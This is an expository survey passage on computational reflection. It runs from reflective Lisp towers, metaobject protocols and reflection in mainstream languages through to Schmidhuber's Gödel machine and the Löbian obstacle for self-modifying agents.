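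Their solution is to run the standard interpreter as machine code but add hooks to it. Whenever one evaluator procedure is about to call another, a hook looks up the called procedure's name in the level 1 environment. If it finds the standard procedure, the machine runs it directly. If it finds a procedure the user wrote, the level 2 interpreter runs it. A program therefore slows down mainly where it uses the procedures it has changed. If variable lookups used to take a tenth of the running time and the new `eval-var` is 30 times slower, the whole program takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long. An implementer can leave out hooks to gain speed, but if only the hook for `eval-var` remains, programs can redefine only `eval-var`.

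The hooks also limit how many levels up a change can be useful. Asai and colleagues nest one `exec-at-metalevel` inside another to change `eval-application` at level 2, so that it prints every procedure call in the level 1 interpreter. Under Black's definition this should produce a long trace, but the actual system prints nothing, because the standard level 1 procedures are machine code. The level 2 interpreter runs only code that users have written at level 1. Asai and colleagues compare the standard procedures to Scheme's built-in `map`, which a programmer can replace but can't edit. So a Black program can rewrite the evaluator only by replacing whole procedures.

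### Specialising an interpreter

Asai and colleagues arrived at the hooks by partial evaluation. A partial evaluator takes a program and some of its inputs, does all the work that depends only on those inputs, and returns a new program that needs only the rest. Consider `evaluate`, the small meta-circular interpreter from earlier, with the expression `(+ x 3)` as its known input and the environment still unknown. None of the tests that it applies to this expression depends on the environment, so the partial evaluator can carry out all ten of them ahead of time, which leaves:

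```
(apply-procedure (look-up '+ env)
                 (list (look-up 'x env) 3))
```

Yoshihiko Futamura described the connection between partial evaluation and compilation in 1971. Specialising an interpreter to a program compiles that program, giving roughly what a simple compiler would produce. Specialising the partial evaluator to an interpreter gives a compiler, and specialising the partial evaluator to itself gives a tool that turns interpreters into compilers.

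Asai and colleagues implemented Black by specialising one interpreter to the text of the interpreter below it. They treated that text as known, but treated the environment holding the evaluator procedures as unknown, since a program may change it at any time. The resulting single interpreter was fast but still had to look up each evaluator procedure by name, and these lookups are the hooks. They did the specialisation by hand because existing partial evaluators couldn't handle the shifts between levels.

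Automatic partial evaluators also have to determine which work to do during compilation and which to leave until the program runs. If they follow every recursive call, they may never finish, or may produce an enormous program. They mustn't print during compilation what the program should print when it runs. In *Partial Evaluator as a Compiler for Reflective Languages* (1995), Asai, Masuhara and colleagues built a partial evaluator with a mechanism for such input and output, and tried it as a compiler for Black. In *Compiling Away the Meta-Level in Object-Oriented Concurrent Reflective Languages Using Partial Evaluation*, Masuhara, Matsuoka and colleagues proposed the same approach for languages in which many objects run at once.

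### Collapsing the tower

Amin and Rompf's core language lets the programmer mark what to leave for later with an operation called `lift`, which turns a value into code that produces that value. The other operations check whether they have received values or code. For example, `+` adds two numbers, but if it is given two pieces of code, it generates code for an addition. An interpreter that applies `lift` to every value it creates therefore generates a program instead of running one, which makes it a compiler.

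"Collapsing Towers of Interpreters" presents an interpreter written only once, with a parameter, `maybe-lift`, in the places where `lift` would go. If `maybe-lift` returns its input unchanged, the result is an ordinary interpreter, and if it is `lift`, the result is a compiler. This technique can collapse a tower of any finite height. Only the interpreter closest to the user's program acts as a compiler. The others run as ordinary interpreters and generate no code, so they leave no trace in the output.

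Amin and Rompf tested this in Pink, a small Lisp, with a factorial program. They compiled it directly, then with one extra interpreter running the compiler, then with two, and got the same code each time. They claim that this holds for every Pink program and any number of levels, based on experiments rather than a formal proof. They also timed the factorials of 0 to 9 in Pink, Purple and two versions of Black, and found, as they expected, that collapsing the levels made the computation faster. Factorials are a very small test of speed. The identical code is better evidence, because it means the extra interpreters don't slow the compiled program, although they do slow compilation.

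Changes to any of the interpreters end up in the compiled code. Amin and Rompf modified a Pink interpreter to log every use of a variable named `n`. The compiled factorial program then contained three extra logging calls, one for each occurrence of `n` in its source.

### Compiled code keeps the old rules

Compiling a reflective language is harder because its evaluation rules may change while the program runs. In 2014 Kenichi Asai made it possible to compile functions in Black, but only under the standard interpreter. He left open whether they could also be compiled under an evaluator that the user had modified. Amin took up this question in the design document for an earlier system, and she and Rompf answered it with Purple.

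A Purple programmer compiles a function by writing `clambda` instead of `lambda`. Amin and Rompf try this on the usual recursive function for the Fibonacci numbers:

```
(clambda (n)
  (if (< n 2) n (+ (fib (- n 1)) (fib (- n 2)))))
```

They first change `eval-var` so that it counts lookups of `n`. Computing the seventh Fibonacci number, 13, takes 41 calls. Of these, 20 recurse and look up `n` three times each, and the other 21 return after two lookups each, for a total of 102 lookups. The counter shows 102 whether the function is interpreted or compiled, so the compiler has followed the modified rules.

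They then restore the standard `eval-var`, set the counter to 0 and run the compiled function again. The counter still goes up to 102, and it stays at 0 only after they recompile the function.

Compilation cuts part of the causal connection that Smith required. A change to the evaluator still affects interpreted code immediately, but compiled code keeps the rules in force when the programmer defined it. Amin and Rompf, following Asai, regard this as unavoidable, since a compiler can't use rules that don't exist yet. But they mention that some compilers that work while a program runs can discard code whose assumptions no longer hold and recompile it, which might avoid the problem.

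Purple is also less flexible than Black. Calling a saved continuation in Black can add a new level to the tower, which is hard for a compiler to handle, so Purple keeps the levels fixed and has one continuation for the whole tower. A collection by the GitHub user namin (2021), *reflective-towers*, links to working versions of the older languages 3-Lisp, Brown, Blond and Black.

### When is it safe to rewrite code?

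Compilers constantly replace expressions with simpler or faster ones. This is safe if the original and its replacement are contextually equivalent, meaning that swapping one for the other inside any program makes no observable difference. In an ordinary language, `(+ x 3)` and `(+ 3 x)` are equivalent as long as `+` means addition.

A fexpr is a procedure that receives the text of its operands instead of their values, and that programs can store and pass around like any other value. According to Shutt (2007), Lisp had fexprs before the early 1960s and abandoned them around 1980 in favour of macros, which rewrite code in a separate phase. The reflective procedures of 3-Lisp and Brown also receive the text of their operands, so what follows applies to them too. Suppose `same-text` is a fexpr that compares the texts of its two operands:

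```
(same-text (+ x 3) (+ x 3))     gives true
(same-text (+ 3 x) (+ x 3))     gives false
```

The second line replaces one `(+ x 3)` in the first with `(+ 3 x)`, and the result changes. The same kind of replacement changes the result for any two expressions M and N with different texts, because `(same-text M M)` is true and `(same-text N M)` is false.

Mitchell Wand concluded in *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (1998) that if any context may inspect the text of its operands, two terms are interchangeable everywhere only if they are identical up to the renaming of bound variables, as `(lambda (x) x)` and `(lambda (y) y)` are. Every useful simplification changes more than variable names, so none is safe in every context.

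A compiler can still simplify an expression if it can establish that the program never inspects that expression, but this takes knowledge of the surrounding program. The text of `(f (+ x 3))` alone doesn't show whether `f` will evaluate its operand or inspect it as an expression.

### Shutt's reply

Shutt traces the problem to how theorists model Lisp in the lambda calculus. They usually represent evaluation as reduction, the calculus's step-by-step rewriting of terms. If one term reduces to another, the two should be interchangeable everywhere. But `(+ 2 3)` evaluates to 5, while `(quote (+ 2 3))` and `(quote 5)` have different values. A calculus that treats evaluation as reduction must therefore forbid reduction inside `quote`, and then reduction no longer guarantees that two terms are interchangeable.

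Shutt's vau calculus makes evaluation explicit. The term `(+ 2 3)` is just a list, and no rule reduces it to 5. To get 5, one has to write a different term, `eval (+ 2 3)`. Slightly simplified, the main rules of a version without environments are:

```
eval (f . operands)           →  combine (eval f) with operands
combine <g> with operands     →  combine g with (eval of each operand)
combine (vau x. body) with t  →  body, with t in place of x
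```

A `vau` term describes a procedure that receives its operand unevaluated. `<g>` denotes an ordinary procedure, which consists of a `vau` procedure `g` and a wrapper that causes the operands to be evaluated first. The first rule leaves the operands unevaluated because it is not yet known which kind of procedure `f` is.

In this calculus, `eval (+ 2 3)` and 5 are interchangeable in every context, including as an operand of `same-text`. The fexpr can take a list apart, so the list `(+ 2 3)` remains distinct from the number 5. But a term that begins with `eval` is a computation in progress, and the fexpr can examine only its result.

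The third rule is exactly the rule by which the lambda calculus applies a function to an argument. Shutt concludes that the lambda calculus was always about procedures that take their operands unevaluated, and that Lisp's `lambda` adds the wrapper. Derivations are longer in Shutt's calculus because it includes the whole process of evaluation. Squaring the sum of 2 and 3 takes twenty steps, compared with three in the lambda calculus. He points out that the extra steps add to what must be reasoned about but don't mean that programs run more slowly.

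This refutes the view that no useful theory of fexprs is possible, but Wand's result still holds for source code. A reader of `(f (+ 2 3))` still can't replace the sum with 5 without knowing what `f` is. If `f` is an ordinary procedure, the calculus's second rule puts `eval` in front of the operand, and the replacement is safe from then on. If `f` is unknown, the compiler has to leave the operand alone. Shutt accepts this consequence and says that fexprs "can really only be partially compiled".

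His reply also assumes that the rules of evaluation stay the same, but a Black program can change them. The expressions `(+ x x)` and `(* 2 x)` have the same value, and neither involves a fexpr. But with the `eval-var` that counts lookups, the first adds 3 to the counter and the second adds 2, so a program can detect that one has replaced the other without inspecting the text of an operand. A compiler for Black could justify even this simple replacement only if it knew which evaluator would be in force when the code runs.

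### Checking code before it runs

The same uncertainty affects static analysis, which checks a program without running it. Even a language with fixed rules is hard to analyse if its programs can build new code as they run. *SEA* (Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a malicious phone app that hides the word "open" among extra letters in a string. When the app runs, it removes those letters and uses the result to find and call the method that opens the camera. A tool that searches the program's text for that call finds nothing. According to Arceri and colleagues, most analyses of such languages ignore reflection, so their assurances can be false.

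The tool SEA computes a set of strings that includes every string a program could build at the point where it runs new code. It represents this set as a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts some strings and rejects others. It then constructs a program that covers all the code in the set, and analyses that as well. This method overestimates what the real program can do, so it may warn of things that never happen, and it loses details such as how many times a loop repeats. New code may itself build and run more code, but SEA follows this only to a fixed depth, beyond which it may miss things the program does.

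## How much reflection do ordinary programming languages offer?

According to Demers and Malenfant, it was clear by the early 1990s that a fully reflective language was too complex to master without some way of dividing it up. Researchers turned to object-oriented programming to do this. An object combines data, held in named slots, with procedures called methods. A program uses an object by sending it a message, such as `print`, and the object's class determines which method runs. A class can inherit slots and methods from another class, its superclass.

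### An interpreter for each object

Maes's 1987 paper *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* presented 3-KRS, an object-oriented language built around reflection. Earlier languages mixed facts about the problem with instructions to the system. For example, a Smalltalk class for people might have one method that computes a person's age and another that prints the object. The `Author` slot of an object representing a book could hold either the book's writer or the programmer who created the object.

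3-KRS gives every object a metaobject, a second object that represents the first and governs its behaviour. For example, the object for a book holds only facts about the book, while its metaobject holds the methods for printing the object, making new instances of it and finding the information it inherits.

Maes obtained these methods by cutting the interpreter into blocks and storing them in metaobjects. Before the system performs an operation on an object, it checks whether the object's metaobject has a non-standard method for that operation. If so, it runs that method, which is ordinary 3-KRS code. Otherwise a built-in interpreter handles the operation directly. Metaobjects have metaobjects too, but the system creates each one only when needed.

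Black's hooks work in much the same way, but replacing `eval-var` in Black affects the whole program below, while a change in 3-KRS can affect a single object. For example, 3-KRS normally lets an object inherit from only one type, which is awkward for Mickey Mouse, who is both a mouse and a human. A programmer can give Mickey a metaobject whose inheritance method searches both types. Other humans, such as John and George, still inherit in the standard way. Objects inherit their metaobjects from their type, so the programmer can change every human at once by changing the type's metaobject.

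Messages are also objects, and each message's metaobject holds the environment and continuation of its evaluation. To trace a message, a programmer temporarily links it to a metaobject that prints something before and after calling the old evaluation method. The message doesn't change, so the programmer has no extra statements to remove afterwards.

### Opening up the Common Lisp Object System

Kiczales, Bobrow and des Rivières (1991), in *The Art of the Metaobject Protocol*, applied the idea to the Common Lisp Object System (CLOS). A generic function in CLOS is a set of methods under one name, and the system chooses among them by the classes of the arguments. A metaobject protocol is a set of generic functions that the object system itself calls. A programmer can write a new method for one of these functions to change how the system treats a chosen kind of class.

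Kiczales, Ashley and colleagues (1993), in *Metaobject protocols*, explain why programmers wanted this. A class `position` might have two slots, x and y, that every instance uses, so an array is the best way to store them. A class `person` might have a thousand slots, of which each instance uses only a few. An array would waste space here, and a hash table, which stores only the entries in use, would be better. No single choice by the language's implementer suits both classes. These are some of the steps that the protocol opens:

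| Step | Generic function | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Making room for a new object | `allocate-instance` | store the slots in a hash table |
| Reading a slot | `slot-value-using-class` | log each access |
| Ordering the superclasses | `compute-class-precedence-list` | follow the rules of an older language |
| Finding the methods for a call | `compute-applicable-methods` | search in a different order |
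| Combining those methods | `compute-effective-method` | run all of them instead of the most specific |

Running extra code at each of these steps would make programs very slow. For the last two steps, the protocol requires that a programmer's version of these functions always give the same result for the same arguments, so the system can call it once for each set of arguments and reuse the stored answer. Kiczales and colleagues say that the protocol then adds no overhead once a program has been running for a while. This rule limits flexibility, since a programmer can't make the choice of method depend on, say, the time of day.

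Des Rivières showed in 1990 that the protocol also contains a reflective tower. Demers and Malenfant explain that CLOS runs a generic function by calling `apply-generic-function`, which is itself a generic function. Each call to it therefore requires another, and an implementation has to stop this regress by handling the standard case directly.

### Logging every access to a slot

Losh (2022), in *Depending in Common Lisp*, works through an example from the 1991 book, a class that logs every use of its slots. Shortened a little, the part that logs reads is:

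```
(defclass monitored-class (standard-class) ())

(defmethod slot-value-using-class :before
    ((class monitored-class) instance slot)
  (format t "Reading ~A of ~A~%"
          (slot-definition-name slot) instance))

(defclass user ()
  ((id :initarg :id) (name :initarg :name))
  (:metaclass monitored-class))
```

The first definition creates a new kind of class that behaves like the standard kind. The second adds a method that runs before the standard one whenever a program reads a slot. The third defines a class, `user`, and its last line makes `user` a class of the new kind.

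Suppose `u` is a user whose `id` is 1, and a program evaluates `(slot-value u 'id)`. In SBCL, a free Common Lisp system, `slot-value` finds the object's class and the description of the slot named `id`, and passes both to `slot-value-using-class`. Since the class is a `monitored-class`, the new method runs first and prints a line, and then the standard method returns 1, all without any change to the code that uses `u`.

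The logging code runs in the same environment as the objects it logs, so it can trigger itself. Suppose the programmer also defines a `print` method for users that displays the user's name. When the logger prints a user, the `print` method reads the `name` slot, which calls the logger again, and so on forever. CLOS doesn't have Black's separate environments, so the programmer has to watch for such loops.

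The connection can also fail in the implementation. A programmer found that four Lisp systems called `slot-value-using-class` for every kind of slot access he tried, while LispWorks, a commercial system, called it for only some. Replying to him in *AMOP question*, Costanza (2014) confirms that LispWorks departs from the protocol. A log of slot accesses that relied on this function in LispWorks would omit some of them without any sign of it.

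Losh ran into stale copies when he let each class choose its own logging function and wanted subclasses to inherit the choice. If a subclass `paid-user` copies the function from `user` at definition time, a later change to `user` leaves the copy out of date. To handle this, the protocol lets a program register one class as dependent on another and runs the program's update code whenever the second class changes.

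### Smalltalk, Java and Python

Smalltalk lets a program change much of its own structure. Bracha and Ungar (2004) point out in *Mirrors* that sending messages to classes is the only way to create a class or add a method, so every Smalltalk programmer uses reflection. A program can read and change its classes and methods, and it can access the stack of unfinished calls through the name `thisContext`. A new method takes effect the next time a message invokes it. However, Bracha and Ungar rate Smalltalk's ability to change the rules of the language as "very limited". Demers and Malenfant also note that Smalltalk runs a compiled form of each method, so editing the source text has no effect until someone recompiles it.

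Java's core reflection is mainly for reading. A program can list a class's fields and methods, create instances, call methods by name and set field values, but it can't add or alter a method. It can load new code while running, but only as new classes, as in the earlier natural join program. Kirby and colleagues explain that only Java's virtual machine (the program that runs compiled Java code) can create the `Class` objects that describe the program. These objects describe the compiled version, which may differ from what the programmer wrote. Bracha and Ungar give the example of a nested class, for which the compiler of the time generated extra methods that then appeared in the list of methods.

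Java also has a debugging interface that can read the stack and make limited changes to a program. The debugger normally runs in a separate process, because if it ran on the virtual machine it was debugging, it could end up waiting for a thread that it had paused itself. This is a practical form of Smith's vantage point problem.

Python is closer to Smalltalk. A program can list the attributes of almost any object, read a function's compiled code and examine the stack. It can add or replace attributes of most objects and classes, and the change takes effect at the next lookup. A class can also define `__getattribute__`, a method Python calls whenever a program reads an attribute of an instance, so a logger like Losh's takes only a few lines. But programs can't alter built-in types such as `int` in the standard implementation, and they can't change what `if` does by assignment.

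Python's treatment of local variables shows what a causal connection adds:

```python
import sys

def f():
    x = 4
    sys._getframe().f_locals['x'] = 10
    return x + 3
```

The middle line of the function finds the record of the current call and sets `x` to 10 in its table of local variables. Before version 3.13, released in 2024, that table was a copy, so `f()` returned 7. From 3.13 on, writing to the table changes the variable itself, so `f()` returns 13. The program can read a correct description of its variables in both versions, but changing that description changes the program only in the newer one.

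### Monkey patching

Monkey patching means replacing a function or method while the program runs. Some AI agents use it to change their own code. Suppose a Python module called `shop` contains a function `tax`:

```python
import shop

old_tax = shop.tax

def logged_tax(price):
    print("taxing", price)
    return old_tax(price)

shop.tax = logged_tax
```

The programmer replaced `eval-var` in Black the same way, except that `tax` is part of the program rather than its interpreter. Code that looks up `shop.tax` after the change gets the new function, but a call already in progress finishes with the old one. A module that earlier ran `from shop import tax` also keeps the old function, because it has its own reference to it.

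The patch exists only in memory. The source file still contains the old function, so restarting the program undoes the change. If someone edits the file instead, the running program keeps the old function until it reloads the module or restarts. Python's tool for showing a function's source reads the file, so after either kind of change it may display code that the program isn't running.

Patches that belong together can also cause errors if a program installs them one at a time. Suppose it replaces the function that writes a file format and then the function that reads it. Between the two assignments, another thread could write a file in the new format and fail to read it back. Strongtalk, a variant of Smalltalk that Bracha and Ungar describe, avoids this by changing copies of the code and installing them all in a single step.

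### Mirrors

Strongtalk also keeps its reflective operations in mirrors, separate objects that a program uses to examine or change other objects. Java code gets the class of a car with `car.getClass()`, a method that every object has. With mirrors, the car would have no reflective methods, and the code would instead call something like `Reflection.reflect(car)` and query the mirror it returns.

Bracha and Ungar argue that this separation lets programmers replace the reflective system. Their example is a class browser, a tool that displays the classes of a program. A browser written with Java's core reflection works only on the program it is part of, because that library's types tie it to one implementation. A browser written with mirrors could examine a program on another machine by using different mirrors. Bracha (2010), in *through looking glass darkly*, adds that Java's designers originally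 meant reflection for debugging, but debugging a separate process then required a second implementation.

Mirrors also let developers leave reflection out of programs that don't use it, which saves memory on small devices and can improve security. Every Smalltalk program uses classes, so it is hard to tell whether a program depends on their reflective methods. Mirrors give reflection a separate entry point, so a program that never refers to it doesn't need reflection. Dubroy's *Design Principles for Metaprogramming* describes the same benefit in Google's language Dart, where a reader can tell from the imported modules whether code uses reflection.

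One drawback of mirrors is that some operations, such as printing, don't clearly belong to either the object or its mirror. Programmers also have to decide whether each new method should accept an object or a mirror. Reflection through mirrors is just as powerful as reflection without them. Code that holds a mirror can ignore the boundaries that objects normally maintain, so the protection depends on which code can obtain one.

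### Logic languages

The self-descriptions so far consist of programs or of the objects that make up programs. Maes points out that when a program describes itself, the same code has to run the system and serve as a basis for reasoning about it, but code that runs fast is often hard to reason about. A declarative self-description instead consists of statements, for example that a computation must finish within a certain time. The interpreter has to work out how to comply, and Maes thought it an open question how far anyone could build such a system.

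Logic languages are a natural place to try. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, such as `mortal(X) :- human(X)`, which states that X is mortal if X is human. To run it, the system searches for a proof of a goal. While it runs, a program can read its rules with `clause`, add rules with `assert` and remove them with `retract`. A basic Prolog interpreter written in Prolog takes only three clauses:

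```
solve(true).
solve((A, B)) :- solve(A), solve(B).
solve(Goal)   :- clause(Goal, Conditions), solve(Conditions).
```

The goal `true` needs no proof. To prove A and B, the interpreter proves A and then B. To prove anything else, it finds a rule whose conclusion matches the goal and proves the rule's conditions. The interpreter is short because it relies on Prolog itself for most operations, including the matching and the search for alternatives. Like the Lisp procedure `evaluate`, it gives a program no access to the workings of the system that runs it, in this case Prolog's own proof search.

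FOL, which Richard Weyhrauch described in 1980, goes further by letting one theory, called a metatheory, make statements about another. Semantic attachment links the metatheory's symbols to the actual structures in the machine, which keeps its statements accurate. Reflection principles carry results between the two theories, so if the metatheory proves that P is provable in a theory T, the system may conclude P in T. Maes warns that it is much harder to show that these two techniques together keep the system and its description consistent.

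She illustrates the method with a small logic program. In John's theory, Greeks are human and Socrates is Greek, but there is no rule about who is mortal. A last rule lets the system also prove a goal by consulting a metatheory, which assumes that John reasons with the same rules as the programmer. One of the programmer's rules is that humans are mortal, so the system can use the metatheory to show that John could prove that Socrates is mortal. It then adds that conclusion to John's theory.

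Maude, a language that José Meseguer and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, has a more complete theory of itself. A Maude program consists of equations and rules for rewriting one expression into another. Maude can represent any of its programs as data, and the underlying logic has a universal theory U that can imitate every other. If ⟨T, t⟩ is the data that represents a theory T and an expression t, then:

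```
T rewrites t to t'   exactly when   U rewrites ⟨T, t⟩ to ⟨T, t'⟩
```

T can be U itself, so this also gives a tower. A Maude program can change the representation of T and run the result with the built-in function `metaReduce`. The change affects only that run and does not alter the program's own rules.

### Nine languages compared

The table shows how far these languages meet Smith's requirements. Its two middle columns show the two directions of the causal connection separately, and the Java entry covers only core reflection.

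| Language | Embedded theory | Does the description follow the system? | Does the system follow the description? | Vantage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Lisp | its interpreter, written in 3-Lisp | yes, for the environment and continuation | yes, for the same state | one level up |
| 3-KRS | metaobjects that hold parts of the interpreter | yes | yes, including the rules for each object | the object's metaobject |
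| CLOS | classes, generic functions and the protocol | yes, apart from stored copies | yes, including the rules at the opened steps | methods that the object system calls |
| Smalltalk | classes, methods and the stack | yes | yes for structure, very little for rules | other objects in the same system |
| Java | compiled classes, fields and methods | yes | only for the values of fields | inside the program |
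| Python | modules, classes, functions and the stack | yes, apart from source text | yes for most structure, little for rules | inside the program |
| Prolog | facts and rules | yes, for rules the program can read | yes for those rules, not for the proof search | inside the program |
| FOL | a metatheory | yes, through semantic attachment | yes, for conclusions it carries down | the metatheory |
| Maude | programs represented as data | only when the program makes a new representation | only in a separate run | the program that holds the data |

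Most of these languages give a program more access to its own structure than to the rules by which it is evaluated, mainly because access to the rules adds so much overhead.

Demers and Malenfant also found in 1995 that no language gave programmers full control over how far a change reaches and how long it lasts. A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp intervenes at a single moment, so applying the same intervention throughout a program requires calling the procedure again each time. In object-oriented languages a change lasts, but it usually applies to particular objects or functions, which makes it awkward to change one aspect of the implementation for every object at once.

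## Can an agent prove that a change to its own reasoning is an improvement?

A reflective language lets a program change how it runs, but has no way to check whether the change is an improvement. Black, for example, accepts an evaluator that gives wrong answers. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what such a program can prove about its own reasoning.

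### The Gödel machine

The machine runs in discrete time steps, and its whole state is a string of bits, s. One part holds inputs from the environment, another holds outputs, and a third holds the software, p. At the start, p consists of two programs that run side by side. One, e, interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for ways to rewrite p.

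A utility function u measures how well the machine can expect to do. In the standard case it is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

```
u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(end), given s and Env ]
```

Env is the state of the environment and r(t) is the reward at time t. A designer could choose a different function, such as one that counts only the worst case.

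The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into p:

| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| The hardware | the instruction pointer goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Rewards and costs | an input of `11` adds 3 to the total reward |
| The environment | its responses follow some computable probability distribution |
| Probability, arithmetic and strings | the usual textbook axioms |
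| The initial state | bits 7 to 9 were `010` at time 1 |
| The goal | the definition of u |

The axioms about the initial state describe p itself, including the axioms. This is possible because a program can compute its own text, as Kleene's theorem shows.

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. A proof technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete a line to save memory. It can also propose a new program, called `switchprog`, and check whether the latest line of the proof justifies running it.

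Another instruction adds a theorem about part of the machine's current state to the proof. If a technique uses it to start reading bits 6 to 9 at time 7,770,000, the theorem might be that those bits were `1001` at time 7,775,555, because reading them took 5,555 steps. Some parts of the state, such as the instruction pointer, change too fast to be read this way. Schmidhuber's instruction therefore checks whether reading a part would alter it, and does nothing if so. The same difficulty led Smith to say that a system can only have access to its state of a moment earlier.

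The searcher is looking for a target theorem, which has this form:

```
u(state at time t, with switchbit = 1)  >  u(state at time t, with switchbit = 0)
```

If `switchbit` is 1, the machine runs `switchprog` at time t; if it is 0, the machine keeps p and continues searching for proofs. The theorem includes a time because checking a proof and switching programs both take time. Once the machine has proved such a theorem, and if t has not passed, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t and hands control to `switchprog`, which can rewrite any part of p, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

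The Gödel machine meets Smith's requirements more fully than 3-Lisp does. Its theory of itself consists of assertions, which a 3-Lisp program can't make. Observations add facts about the machine's state to the theory, much as semantic attachment does in FOL, and proving a target theorem changes the machine.

### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main result is that a self-rewrite made this way is globally optimal, meaning that running `switchprog` now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce some other program later.

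The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of keeping the current program p, which includes the gains from rewrites the proof searcher would find later. Suppose the machine can expect 100 units of reward if it never changes. Rewrite A would raise this to 110 but would delete the proof searcher. If the machine kept p, the searcher would soon find rewrite B, which is worth 150. Keeping p is therefore worth 150, so A is not better than keeping p, and the machine should not be able to prove that it is. As a result, the machine doesn't get stuck with the first small improvement it finds.

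The theorem assumes that u has a formal definition and that the axioms are consistent, meaning free of contradictions. The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true, at least in what they imply about rewrites. An axiom that robots survive falls from cliffs need not contradict the others, but a machine that used it might prove that driving off a cliff was an improvement. "Optimal" is also relative to the initial proof searcher, since the comparison covers only the programs that this searcher would go on to find.

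### Why nobody has built one

Schmidhuber's own proof search shows part of the problem. It gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer programs, and shares out the running time accordingly:

```
in phase i = 1, 2, 3, ...
  for each program w with P(w) at least 1/2^i
    run w for at most 2^i × P(w) steps
```

A program with probability 1/8 gets 128 steps in phase 10. The method finds a proof within a constant factor of the time the fastest technique would need, which computer scientists call an optimal order of complexity. But the constant is 1/P(w), where P(w) is the probability of that technique. If the language has ten instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search could take about 3,000 years to reach that technique's first step. The machine can in principle rewrite its searcher to remove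 such delays, but it has to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

The axioms are a second problem. Schmidhuber describes a world in which the best behaviour is to press a lever over and over, while the machine's initial program spends a long time setting itself up. A short proof shows that it should stop setting up and start pressing. For a task such as writing better software, nobody has axioms from which one could prove that a given rewrite raises expected reward. Axioms of probability can represent uncertainty, as Schmidhuber replies, but someone still has to specify which probability distributions the world might follow, and the proof has to cover the rest of the machine's lifetime.

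Schmidhuber ended his Gödel machine paper by asking which theorems a designer should add to the axioms to make a practical machine possible. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-wrote, calls the Gödel machine the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement. It says that earlier self-improving systems in general were hard to scale because they had to search huge spaces of low-level code or network weights.

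Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber built learners that used measurements instead of proofs. Their success-story algorithm tracked the reward after each self-modification and undid modifications that weren't followed by a lasting rise in reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system built on language models, also tests its changes.

### What a theory can prove about itself

Even with unlimited time and true axioms, a proof-based agent faces a problem when it reasons about its own proofs. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Proofs in T are finite strings, so numbers can encode them, and T can make statements about what T proves. Logicians write □P for the sentence "T proves P". Three rules govern it:

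1. If T proves P, then T proves □P.
2. T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
3. T proves that if □P, then □□P.

A reflection principle goes in the other direction. It is the statement □P → P, or "if T proves P, then P". Anyone who believes the axioms of T will accept it for every P. But T itself can prove hardly any of it, according to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

```
If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.
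```

So T can prove the reflection principle for P only when it can already prove P, in which case the principle adds nothing. The proof uses a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then P". A logician can build L in much the same way as a programmer builds a quine. Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these lines:

```
 1.  L ↔ (□L → P)          by the construction of L
 2.  □L → □(□L → P)        from 1, by the first two rules
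 3.  □L → (□□L → □P)       from 2, by the second rule
 4.  □L → □□L              by the third rule
 5.  □L → □P               from 3 and 4
 6.  □P → P                the assumption
 7.  □L → P                from 5 and 6
 8.  L                     from 1 and 7
 9.  □L                    from 8, by the first rule
10.  P                     from 7 and 9
```

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that T is consistent, since it rules out a proof of P in T. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

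### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a robot has the goal G, that nobody gets hurt. It takes an action b only if T proves b → G, "if the robot does b, nobody gets hurt". The robot could now replace itself with a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. This looks safe, and the robot would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor does b only if T proves b → G.
2. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
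3. So whatever the successor does, nobody gets hurt.

Step 2 is a reflection principle, and the robot needs it for every action the successor might take. If T proved step 2 for every b, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove b → G for every b, including "if the robot drives into a crowd, nobody gets hurt". If T proved the reflection principle for every sentence, it would prove 0 = 1 and hence everything. The robot therefore can't complete the argument unless its theory is inconsistent, in which case it would approve any action.

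Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent is one that would approve building successors much like itself, so that its design repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy.

The robot could avoid step 2 by finding each of the successor's proofs in advance, since it would then have proved each b → G itself. But it would have to do all the successor's thinking, which would make the successor pointless. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a theory of self-improvement must cover the case in which an agent can't predict what its successor will do. They named the problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is to write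 characters more intelligent than their author. Their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists it among the open problems in designing reliable agents.

### A countdown of theories

A theory can't prove its own reflection principle, but a stronger theory can. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, which says that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. If each robot builds a successor with the next weaker theory, step 2 goes through:

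| Generation | Theory | Successors it can approve in general |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | those that use T₂ or weaker |
| Second | T₂ | those that use T₁ or T₀ |
| Third | T₁ | those that use T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | none of these |

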